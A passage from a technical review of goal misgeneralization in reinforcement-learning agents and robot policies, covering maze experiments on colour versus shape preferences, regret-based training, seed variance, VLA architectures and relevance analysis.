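Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent saw a shrunken image of the maze, in which the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. In many trials, the agent may have chosen the only object it could see.

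They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and the colours were pure. This cut the time to train an agent from 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000. The first 100 learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. These agents differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent then faced 1,000 new mazes with two objects.

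Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for the line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time because the object was in its path. They therefore counted an agent that chose an object in 80% of trials as fully preferring it.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference and moved just as efficiently. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Changing the line's colour had apparently turned a preference for colour into one for shape in some agents but not others.

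The likely explanation lies in how a computer stores an image. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects look like this to the agent:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
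| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training rewards both methods equally. An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes for the yellow gem instead. One that relies on the red channel cannot see a green line and also goes for the gem.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents that preferred one line split about evenly between the two colours. Many others had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. An agent's preference for green over red also helped predict how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56).

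That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it prioritised shape over colour. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line, which appears in only one colour channel against a black background. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents not to misgeneralize, but the agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers have no explanation for this split.

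An experimenter who tested only "yellow" against "line" would have misdescribed what many of these agents had learned. A robot policy could also rely on a feature that people wouldn't think of as a goal, such as brightness in one part of the image. Moving the camera or changing the arm could remove that feature while the cup still looked the same to a person.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the encoding deliberately. Their agent, a mouse in a maze, had to reach a piece of cheese that usually lay on a dish in training. The input was a stack of grids, in which one grid marked the cheese and one or more identical grids marked the dish. With a single dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust, even when the cheese and dish were apart in only a few training levels. Extra copies of the dish grid made the agent much more likely to learn to go for the dish, though they added no information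 and the reward stayed the same.

Robot policies may face a similar imbalance. A robot's appearance, joint readings and body description can all identify it, while the instructions for two tasks may differ by a single word. If repetition has the same effect here, it could make a policy more likely to learn the body shortcut even when the instruction is an equally good guide. The dish experiment makes this plausible, but none of these studies has shown it in robots.

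### Goals left over from earlier training

A policy may also start a round of training with goals it learned earlier. Brown and Young studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 298 agents and 190 different training sequences. Each agent learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Many then trained on a second target, and some sequences included another object that earned no reward.

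The researchers tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes absent from training. For each pair, they ran 100 trials and recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training had never required the agents to rank these objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

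P(A over B) = σ(V_A − V_B)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. Agents also kept earlier goals, so one trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two targets shared a feature, as a red diamond and a red cross do, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

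Brown and Young reproduced these effects with a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It simulates training on ten hidden numbers, w, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features as ones and zeros. S is a table, the same for every agent, that describes how easily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.

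During a training stage without a distracting object, the model repeatedly calculates the target's value v. It takes σ(v) as the probability that the agent goes to the target rather than nowhere, and then moves w in the direction

(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

The last factor, Sᵀφ, limits the change to the directions associated with the target's features. The first factor shrinks as the target's value v grows, and learning stops when this factor reaches zero at v = 1/τ, where τ is a constant fitted to the data. The next stage starts from the w that the previous stage produced.

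A simplified case shows why training history matters. Suppose that features don't affect one another, that all values start at 0, and that learning stops when the target's value reaches 2. The agent first trains on a red diamond, so red and diamond each rise to 1. When it moves on to a red cross, red already supplies 1 of the 2 needed. Red and cross split the remaining 1 equally, so red ends at 1.5 and cross at 0.5.

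| Invented training sequence | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent in the second row trained most recently on the red cross, which has a value of 2, but the red diamond now has a value of 2.5. The model therefore predicts that the agent will choose the diamond in about 62% of the trials in which it reaches either object. If the two targets shared no feature, the second stage would not change the values learned in the first, and the order would make no difference. Brown and Young's agents followed this pattern, showing strong order effects only when the targets shared a feature.

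An unrewarded object in the maze adds another term to the update, which lowers the value of that object's features. The effect is stronger the more likely the agent is to choose the object. Putting a bowl on the bench while training a robot to fetch a cup might help for the same reason, as long as the robot sometimes goes for the bowl and gets no reward.

Brown and Young compared the full model with versions that ignored part of the training history. The table shows the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is a perfect match.

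| Model | Tested on held-out training sequences | Fitted to one-stage training, tested on two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's preferences clearly depended on what it had trained on, and the last stage alone was not enough to predict them. The order of the stages added little on average, although it could change an individual agent's preferences considerably. Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one seed per agent, so a surprising preference in a single agent could come from its seed instead of its training history. The average patterns are more reliable because each is based on many agents.

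Engineers who add robots to a policy one after another create a training sequence too. Suppose a white arm first learns to fetch a red cup, and a black arm then learns to fetch a red bowl. If the policy already goes for red things, the second stage may teach it little about bowls. A third arm that faces both objects might then favour the cup because the cup came first. Successive bodies often share tasks, objects or colours, and shared features produced the order effects in the mazes. A fair test would train the policy in both orders, and on both arms at once, before testing it on the third.

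### Training where the wrong goal costs most

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to settle the choice of goal by training more often on levels that separate the candidates. They did not tell the training method which levels these were. Instead, it looked for levels with high regret, meaning levels in which the current policy earns much less than it could. For policy π in level θ, the regret is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

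where V is the expected total reward and the maximum covers every possible policy π′.

In one of their mazes, the cheese was usually in a corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret in those levels, and a regret close to 1 in levels where the cheese is elsewhere and within reach. If levels of the second kind are rare, they barely lower the mouse's average reward, but its worst-case regret is still close to 1. Minimax-regret training aims for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, so ignoring the cheese is a serious error even if the cheese is rarely outside the corner.

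Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this objective rules out large losses from a wrong goal if the policy can observe everything relevant about the level. One policy can then do as well as possible in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the policy's average reward is at most ε below the best achievable, for any mixture of the levels that the designers defined. If something important is hidden, this bound increases by the regret that no policy could avoid.

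Real training only approximates this. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it draws new levels, runs the current policy on them and estimates the regret without updating the policy. In others, it trains the policy on stored levels and revises their estimates. Levels with high regret stay in the store and so appear more often in training. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, to produce similar ones.

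Domain randomization, the baseline, draws levels from a fixed mixture. It needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in the corner maze and in a version of the keys-and-chests game, and about 1% in the dish maze. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% in the corner maze. ACCEL remained robust in all three games with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000, if it could calculate the regret exactly.

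Training longer with domain randomization was a poor substitute for using regret-based methods. In the dish maze, when 0.1% of training levels distinguished between the goals, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

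Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward in each level, which the researchers could compute for their small mazes. The practical alternative uses the highest reward the policy has earned in that level. This worked badly with keys and chests because the distinguishing levels had few chests, so the policy rarely earned a high reward by chance. The method therefore underestimated both the best possible reward and the regret, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is a more recent attempt to improve such estimates.

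The same weakness could matter if the levels included robot bodies. If the policy has not yet learned to control a body, its best score so far with that body is low, so the estimated regret would be low too. The training method might therefore skip the body on which the policy has the most to learn.

Still, regret suits varied bodies better than a simpler worst-case measure would. If training selected the bodies with the lowest reward, it would keep choosing arms too short to reach the cup. Regret is zero for those arms, because no policy could do better with them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw the same kind of problem when they selected maze levels for low reward. In the corner maze, levels with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixtures, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

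Regret-based training also needs access to levels that separate the goals. When the training mixture contained none, ACCEL's usual edits could not create any, and the agents misgeneralized. Allowing edits to move the cheese freely solved the problem. For robots, the simulator would need to be able to vary whatever separates the goals, such as the positions of the cup and bowl or the length of the arm.

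The reward must also be correct in those levels. A reward for putting "an object" on a plate works while the cup is the only object in reach, but it would also reward a longer arm for putting the bowl there. Searching for high regret would not expose that mistake, since the policy would earn full reward. Policies trained only on demonstrations have no reward from which to calculate regret, so engineers would need another way to decide which new demonstrations to collect.

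### How many training runs a comparison needs

Suppose two robot policy designs each learn the wrong goal in half of their training runs. If researchers train each design once, there is a 50% chance that only one policy will learn the intended goal. The researchers might then credit its design for a difference that was due to chance.

Averages can hide this variation. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that networks trained on an addition task with different seeds fell into successful and failing groups. A result from one seed, or the average of a few, tends to resemble the most common outcome. If the policies trained for one robot design fetch the cup in 50% of trials on average, every policy could be choosing at random, or some could always fetch the cup while others always fetch the bowl. Reporting each seed separately would distinguish these cases.

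More test trials can't replace more training runs. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, write the uncertainty in a comparison of two models as

SE_total² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

where SE_test comes from the limited number of test cases, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. Extra trials shrink only the first term. In simulations based on medical imaging, Sanchez and colleagues set the variation between seeds at just 1 percentage point. Apparent improvements of about 1 point were then highly likely to be false, however large the test set was. If half of a robot design's policies always fetch the cup and half always fetch the bowl, the standard deviation between seeds is 50 points.

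The number of seeds needed depends on how common the wrong goal is. If it appears in 10% of runs, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it, and 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Most robotics laboratories can't do enough runs to reliably find rarer cases. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding another would require more than 1,500 runs.

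Comparing even ordinary performance can require many seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method with 20 seeds in eight simulated environments. With only three of those seeds, the uncertainty ranges overlapped for most of training, and it was unclear which method was better.

Testing on physical robots also adds noise. Cowling (2026) ran 1,340 trials of one pick-and-place task on a low-cost arm for *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*. When the same trained policy repeated a set of ten trials, the number of successes changed by two on average. A gap of two successes between policies trained from different seeds is therefore weak evidence that they learned anything different. If one policy picks up the bowl in all ten trials and the other picks up the cup in all ten, test noise is a much less likely explanation.

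## Which architectures make skilled but misdirected behaviour more or less likely?

Even with enough training runs, a simple count of wrong deliveries can mislead engineers who are comparing two policy designs. To deliver the wrong object skilfully on a new robot, a policy has to control the new body and also aim at the wrong thing. The chance of this is the product of two factors:

P(skilled but misdirected) = P(skill transfers) × P(wrong goal, given that skill transfers)

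A design can lower the second factor and still produce more misdirected behaviour. In the invented comparison below, two policies have to fetch a red cup with an unfamiliar arm while a blue bowl is nearby.

| Invented design | Skill transfers | Wrong goal, given skill | Delivers the bowl | Delivers the cup | Delivers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

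When it can control the arm, design B is more likely than design A to choose the cup. It still delivers the bowl more than twice as often, because it can control the arm in four times as many trials. To deliver the bowl less often than A, B would have to choose it in fewer than 12.5% of the trials where it can control the arm. B is probably the better policy for most jobs, since it succeeds in 56% of trials instead of 10%. But more than half of its failures are skilled deliveries of the wrong object, compared with a ninth of A's.

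The two wrong-goal rates may also come from different kinds of trial. Perhaps A controls only arms that closely resemble the training arm, while B's rate also includes trials on less similar arms. Comparing the designs on bodies that both can control would be fairer.

A policy can become more skilled without its goal becoming more accurate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a planning agent that predicts each state s_t with a transition model, p(s_t | s_(t−1), a_(t−1)), and estimates its reward r_t with a separate reward model, p(r_t | s_t). If the reward model overvalues bowls, a better transition model will help the agent find good ways to fetch the bowl with the new arm. Methods that usually improve generalization could therefore be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

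This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it assumes the agent has separate models for prediction and reward. Most of the robot policies discussed so far go straight from observations to actions. Whether they contain anything like a reward model is an open question, and in a single network a change that improves control might also improve the choice of target. So better control can make misdirected behaviour more common, but we can't tell from the argument how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to measure both control and choice of target on an unseen body.

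### A separate place for the goal

In the policies of Devin and colleagues, swapping the task module should correct a wrong goal without disturbing the robot's control. Their block-reaching test gives some support for this, but it used a familiar arm, so it doesn't show that a task module would steer an unseen arm equally well.

An explicit goal input, such as a target position or an instruction, offers similar control in principle, but it may have little effect on the trained policy's behaviour. For example, OpenVLA-OFT hardly ever followed the conflicting instructions that Fang and colleagues gave it.

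Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, tried something in between. They trained VLAs to predict three kinds of description along with their actions: a box around the object to handle, a phrase such as "move left and down", and the path of the hand across the image. These look much the same whichever robot does the task. The policies learned from simulated demonstrations by three robots and then from 50 demonstrations per task on each new robot, so this was not zero-shot transfer. On three of the four tasks, learning the descriptions improved success by about 15 to 19 points when the training data included other robots, and by 5 points when it did not.

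Of the descriptions, the hand's path helped most and the box around the target helped least, even though the box identifies the target most directly. This suggests that the descriptions improved control more than they improved the choice of object. The policies did almost as well when they skipped the descriptions and produced only actions, so they did not need the box to choose a target. An engineer who saw a policy draw a box around a cup therefore could not be sure that the arm would go there.

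Some of the best evidence of skill on unseen bodies comes from limb policies trained to run, such as MetaMorph and ModuMorph. But if they learned to follow the longest limb instead of running forward, the shared network would apply the same wrong rule to every new body. These policies have no goal input, so an engineer couldn't correct the error by changing it.

### Hiding the body from the policy

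A policy cannot use the robot's appearance as a cue if it cannot see the robot. *Cloak* hides the gripper from the robot's wrist camera, where it fills a large part of every image. The aim was to transfer skills to new hands, but the same method could remove a possible shortcut.

Their software uses the joint readings and the gripper's known shape to work out which pixels the gripper covers. The policy's vision network divides the image into 256 patches, and a patch counts as hidden if the gripper covers more than half of it. The patches then exchange information through

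softmax(QKᵀ/√d + A) V

where A is −∞ in the columns of hidden patches and 0 elsewhere. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so nothing in the hidden patches reaches the rest of the network. The outline of the hidden area could still give the gripper away. During training, the researchers therefore added random bars to the outline and cut random discs out of it. On a new hand, a geometric conversion matches two of its fingertips to the tips of the original gripper.

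They fine-tuned π0.5 on recordings from one type of arm and gripper, then ran 48 trials on each of four robots. The unmasked policy used the same fingertip conversion on the new robots, so the mask was the main difference. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Robot | No mask | Mask with fixed outline | Mask with varied outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and gripper from training | 77.1 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
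| Same arm, unseen gripper | 37.5 | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| Unseen arm and gripper | 43.8 | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Same arm, unseen five-fingered hand | 16.7 | 39.6 | 62.5 |

These large gains on unseen bodies probably reflect the first factor. In the example rollouts, the unmasked policy's errors look like poor aim: it aimed off target with the five-fingered hand, and on the unseen arm it grasped a marker together with the bowl that held it. The fine-tuning data came from a single type of robot, so they contained no link between body and task for the mask to break.

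Researchers could test whether hiding the body prevents wrong goals by training policies with and without the mask on data where a white arm always fetches cups and a black arm always fetches bowls. They would also have to hide the arm from the second camera, whose view *Cloak* does not mask. But hiding too much can hurt performance. In *Cloak*, removing the wrist camera altogether reduced average task progress on the training robot from 89.3% to 36.5%.

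Suzuki, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning*, took the opposite approach and gave the policy more information about the body. They added a token for each joint to π0.5, along with a description of the joint's axis, limits and other properties. In alternating layers, each joint could exchange information only with its neighbours. On a simulated Panda arm, average success rose from 19.7% to 47.4%. Success at putting a can in a mug rose from 15.7% to 77.7%, but success at putting a cube in a bowl fell from 18.3% to 5.7%. Training and testing used the same type of arm.

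Information about the body can therefore help with control, but a policy could also use it to infer the task. One compromise is to have one part of the policy choose the target first, and to give the details of the body only to the part that carries out the movement. This resembles the design used by Devin and colleagues. It works only if the part that chooses the target can't recognise the robot in some other way.

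### Policies that carry over by symmetry

*Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* describes a policy that adapts automatically when engineers define a robot's coordinates differently. Its aim is

π(g∘m, I, L) = g∘π(m, I, L)

Here m contains the positions and orientations of the hand and camera relative to the robot's base, I is the images and L is the instruction. The operation g converts everything to the new coordinates. If the policy has this property, called equivariance, changing the coordinates changes the command to match and leaves the physical movement unchanged.

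The network predicts a hand movement φ as seen from the camera, and a fixed formula turns it into a target pose for the hand:

a = C φ C⁻¹ E

where C is the camera's pose and E the hand's current pose, both relative to the base. If the new base coordinates differ by a transformation B, then C becomes BC and E becomes BE. The formula now gives

BC φ (BC)⁻¹ BE = B (C φ C⁻¹ E) = Ba

so the command changes exactly as the coordinates did, with the same φ. The researchers used a slightly modified formula in practice, because errors in the camera's measured position would otherwise have distorted the movement.

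In the test on the unseen Fanuc arm described earlier, this policy succeeded in 94% of trials, compared with 98% on the UR5, while policies with other action formats failed completely. That test also changed the coordinates, which particularly favours this design. A simpler version of the policy that discarded all information about the robot's configuration did worst on LIBERO, which again suggests that control benefits from knowing something about the body.

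The symmetry preserves a wrong goal as faithfully as it preserves skill, because the images and the instruction are the same on both sides of the equation. If the policy goes for the bowl in one set of coordinates, it must make the same movement in the other, as long as the images stay the same. A different arm also changes the images, and the equation guarantees nothing about how the network will respond to that.

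A second experiment tested how well the new policy chose between objects, using a real Piper arm and fine-tuning demonstrations from that arm. With only the requested vegetable and a plate on the table, the new policy succeeded in all 30 trials and π0 in 26. With other vegetables added, the new policy succeeded in 29 and π0 in 11. The extra vegetables evidently made π0 less reliable, but the symmetry may not explain the difference between the policies, because their networks and pretraining differed as well as their action formats.

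Building rotational symmetry into limb policies could rule out some wrong goals. If a simulated creature's target always lies to the north in training, an ordinary policy could learn "run north" instead of "run to the target". Suppose the policy instead has no compass reading and is built so that rotating the whole scene about the vertical axis rotates its movements by the same angle. It then cannot represent "run north", because that rule would keep the creature's heading the same after the rotation.

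A policy with symmetry about the vertical axis cannot learn proxies tied to a fixed direction, but it could still learn "run the way you are facing" or "move in the direction of the longest limb", because those directions turn with the creature. It could learn the first rule if the creature always started out facing its target. Such body-based proxies are more likely to cause trouble on a new body. The definition of the symmetry determines which proxies it rules out, but experiments are needed to show whether these policies pursue wrong goals less often on unseen bodies.

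### Splitting a VLA into sight and instruction

A VLA can disregard its instruction if the images already reveal the task. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, worked out how little this costs during training. Let H(a | v) be the uncertainty about the correct action a given the images v, and H(a | v, ℓ) the uncertainty that remains when the instruction ℓ is known too. Then

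0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Once the images are known, the instruction can reduce uncertainty about the action by at most H(ℓ | v), the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If the images almost determine the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, and a policy that uses only the images can reach almost the lowest possible training loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly argue that pursuing a proxy goal lowers average training performance only slightly because few training levels distinguish it from the intended goal.

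Xu and colleagues estimated H(ℓ | v) by training a classifier to predict the instruction from a single image. The estimate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for the LIBERO tasks they used and 0.072 for their own pick-and-place data. Both are low, since two equally likely instructions would give 0.69 with natural logarithms.

Their policy, BayesVLA, separates the two sources of information:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π_p(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

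The prior π_p gives the probability of each action from the images alone, and the likelihood L measures how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose the prior gives a 70% chance to grasping the bowl and 30% to grasping the cup, while the instruction to fetch the cup has a likelihood of 0.9 for the cup and 0.1 for the bowl. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.27 for the cup and 0.07 for the bowl, so the policy chooses the cup 79% of the time. If the prior gave the bowl 99%, the policy would choose the cup only 8% of the time under the same instruction. A black arm in the image could produce such a prior if black arms had nearly always fetched bowls in training.

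For grasping, Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the prior from AnyGrasp, an existing model that proposes ways to grip the objects in view. A separate part, trained on robot data, scores the proposals against the instruction and chooses one. For movements after the grasp, they first trained a network without instructions. They then froze most of it and trained the final action layer along with new layers that receive the instruction. The frozen layers have already learned what they can from the images, so any further reduction in the training loss should come mainly from using the instruction.

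In simulated pick-and-place tasks with familiar objects, BayesVLA succeeded in 84% of trials, π0.5 in 48% and π0 in 26%. π0 often picked the wrong object, whereas π0.5 mostly understood the instruction but gripped badly, so much of BayesVLA's advantage over π0.5 probably came from better control. The difference in goals was clearer on a real Piper arm. When asked for a grape in a cluttered scene, π0.5 frequently went for an eggplant of a similar colour, while BayesVLA made few such errors. All the test robots had appeared in the training data, so these results cover new objects and scenes but not unseen bodies.

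Lian and colleagues used the same decomposition to design a training objective. LangForce favours actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it would be from the images alone:

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The policy collects the information it needs for acting in 64 learned tokens. Its language model reads from left to right, so these tokens have access only to the images when they come before the instruction, and to both when they come after it. Training runs both orders and minimises

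(1 − λ) L_both + λ L_images − β R

where L_both and L_images are the action-prediction losses for the two orders and R is an estimate of the log ratio above. Lian and colleagues set λ to 0.3 and β to 0.1. Only the order with access to both is used on the robot.

Lian and colleagues tested the tokens and new objective together on four SimplerEnv tasks with the WidowX arm, a type included in training, and average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the tokens alone gave 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from the new objective rather than the change in architecture.

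*APT* applies the two-stage idea to the action part of a VLA, the network that turns the vision-language model's output into movements. Engineers usually start this part from random weights. In *APT*, researchers first trained it on images and actions without instructions, while keeping the vision-language model fixed. They then doubled its number of layers, added the instructions and trained it further. Features from the vision-language model enter each layer through an adjustable gate:

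h_in^(i+1) = h_out^(i) + σ(w_i) · φ_i(v, ℓ)

where h_out^(i) is the output of layer i, φ_i contains features from the vision-language model, and w_i is a learned number that controls how much of them gets through. On the pick-and-place benchmark, the first stage raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%. It also helped when the researchers applied it to two other common VLA designs, though less in the one that mixes the vision-language model's features directly into every layer.

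LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO, shows that fixing one kind of wrong goal may make another more likely. It either swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction, or keeps the scene and changes the instruction to request a different object. The table gives success rates in percent for the Spatial, Object and Goal task groups, in that order.

| Policy | Objects swapped | Different object requested |
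|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 20 / 17 / 38 | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| LangForce | 11 / 10 / 4 | 48 / 10 / 11 |
| APT, with the vision-language model also trained | 62 / 24 / 10 | 62 / 17 / 20 |

LangForce did better than π0.5 when the instruction changed and worse when the objects moved. *APT* suggests that pushing the policy strongly to use language may have weakened its use of its cameras. That would fit the errors Zhang and colleagues observed, in which the arm responded to the instruction by going to where the requested object used to be. The success rates alone cannot confirm this explanation. *APT*'s own low score with swapped objects in the Goal group has a different cause. Its policy usually followed the instruction but sometimes failed to avoid obstacles.

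*APT*, described earlier, comes closer to separating the factors by counting language and execution errors. Its policy pursued the wrong goal clearly less often than π0.5 did, without much loss of skill, but the test used an arm for which both policies had training data.

### How much is due to the architecture?

A module may not learn the function it is named for. In Devin and colleagues' design, the task module receives the position of the arm's tip. If each arm starts from its own resting pose, the module can identify the arm from the first reading. It could then learn to reach for the black block on short arms and to reach as far as possible on long ones, provided that both rules worked in training. Devin and colleagues warn that the robot module can also learn part of the task.

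Changing the data can also remove a shortcut without changing the architecture. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, π0 stopped following the camera cue altogether. Xu and colleagues' bound helps explain why a modest change could be enough. If a black arm fetches the bowl in every demonstration of a scene, the instruction adds no information, and a policy that ignores it performs no worse in training. If the arm fetches the cup in 10% of them, the uncertainty about the instruction is 0.47 bits, nearly half the 1 bit from an even split. Fetching a cup and fetching a bowl take different movements, so a policy with any architecture would then perform worse in training if it ignored the instruction.

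The same equation can give very different results depending on the implementation. In one variant of BayesVLA, a separately trained classifier steered the prior's movements towards the instruction. The success rate fell to zero on every pick-and-place test because the classifier was sensitive to irrelevant cues and pushed the movements off course.

Published advantages may also depend on how well the researchers trained the competing policy. In tests by Xu and colleagues, BayesVLA scored 84% with familiar objects and 56% with unseen ones, while π0.5 scored 48% and 38%. In *APT*, which follows the same benchmark and comes from many of the same researchers, π0.5 scored 84% and 70%. Its scores rose by at least as much as BayesVLA's original advantage over it, though the benchmark or the training settings may have changed between the two papers.

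Engineers seldom have data for every pair of body and task. If each of the 22 robots in Open X-Embodiment had to demonstrate each of its 527 skills, the collection would need 11,594 pairs, and some robots could not perform some of the skills. A new robot would add 527 pairs, all without data in a zero-shot test. Lian and colleagues describe collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible as a fundamental, long-term solution, but they point out that re-recording existing data is expensive and that even broad collections can contain local links between scene and task. Their training objective makes better use of the recordings that laboratories already have.

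The experiment with the third object suggests that engineers may not need every pair. But if no examples in the training data separate the intended goal from the proxy, a new architecture cannot learn the difference from that data. BayesVLA succeeded in only 10% of the LIBERO-PRO trials that requested a different object. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of instructions in the training data.

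An architecture can, however, bring in knowledge from elsewhere. BayesVLA uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how similar each image patch is to the instruction. It multiplies the patch's features by that score, which gives more weight to patches that match words such as "red cup". Xu and colleagues kept CLIP fixed, so it could not learn from their robot data that black arms fetch bowls. This use of outside knowledge seems the best reason to expect architecture to help a policy choose the right goal on a new body. The layers trained on top of CLIP could still learn the shortcut, though, and no one has tested the design on an unseen robot without giving it demonstrations first.

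The table gives each structure two evidence grades, one for each factor. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from a change other than a new body, such as new objects, new instructions or unseen pairs of familiar robots and tasks.

| Structure | Evidence that it helps skill transfer | Evidence that it affects the choice of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate task module or goal input | Inferred, mainly from unseen pairs | Inferred; swapping task modules redirects an arm, but VLAs often disregard instructions |
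| Goal only in shared limb weights | Tested on unseen bodies | Conjecture |
| Predicting boxes, phrases and hand paths | Inferred; the new robots had 50 demonstrations per task | Conjecture |
| Hiding the gripper from the wrist camera | Tested on unseen bodies | Conjecture |
| Describing the joints to the policy | Inferred from tests on familiar robots | Conjecture |
| Symmetry under changes of coordinates | Tested on one unseen arm | Conjecture; the equation implies that a wrong goal carries over |
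| Symmetry under changes of direction in limb policies | Conjecture | Conjecture; it would exclude fixed directions but not body-based proxies |
| Visual prior with a separate instruction-dependent part | Inferred from new objects and scenes | Inferred from new instructions and competing objects |

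## How does relevance analysis work, and what has it revealed about policies?

Relevance analysis estimates how much each input or module contributed to a policy's output. It can help identify which input caused a fault, whereas counting wrong deliveries can only show that a fault exists. If an arm reaches for the wrong end of the bench, the analysis might show that the direction of its reach depended mostly on the arm's colour and hardly at all on the cup's position.

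A common method is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. An analyst picks one output of the network, such as its score for reaching right, and treats that score as the total relevance to share out. Working backwards, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the basic rule layer by layer. If unit i has activation a_i and its connection to unit j has weight w_ij, it contributes z_ij = a_i w_ij and receives the relevance

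R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) R_j

The fraction is the share of unit j's total input that came from unit i. These shares add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance as the output. At the inputs, the analyst can display the relevance of each pixel as a heatmap, or list the relevance of each joint reading.

### A policy with two inputs

Suppose that in training the red cup stood at the right end of the bench for a white arm and at the left end for a black arm. A tiny invented policy has two inputs. The cup's position t is +1 for right and −1 for left, and the arm's colour c is +1 for white and −1 for black. The score for reaching right is

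2h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = max(0, t + 3c) and h₂ = max(0, 2t − c)

The score for reaching left has the same form with the signs of t and c reversed. The arm goes to the end with the higher score.

With the white arm and the cup on the right, t and c are both 1, so h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 1. The right score is then 9 and the left score is 0. Of the 9, h₁ contributed 8 and h₂ contributed 1, and these amounts are their relevance. A quarter of the input to h₁ came from the cup and three quarters from the colour, so its 8 splits into 2 and 6. The input to h₂ was 2 from the cup and −1 from the colour, so its 1 splits into 2 and −1. The cup's total relevance is 4 and the colour's is 5, which again add up to 9.

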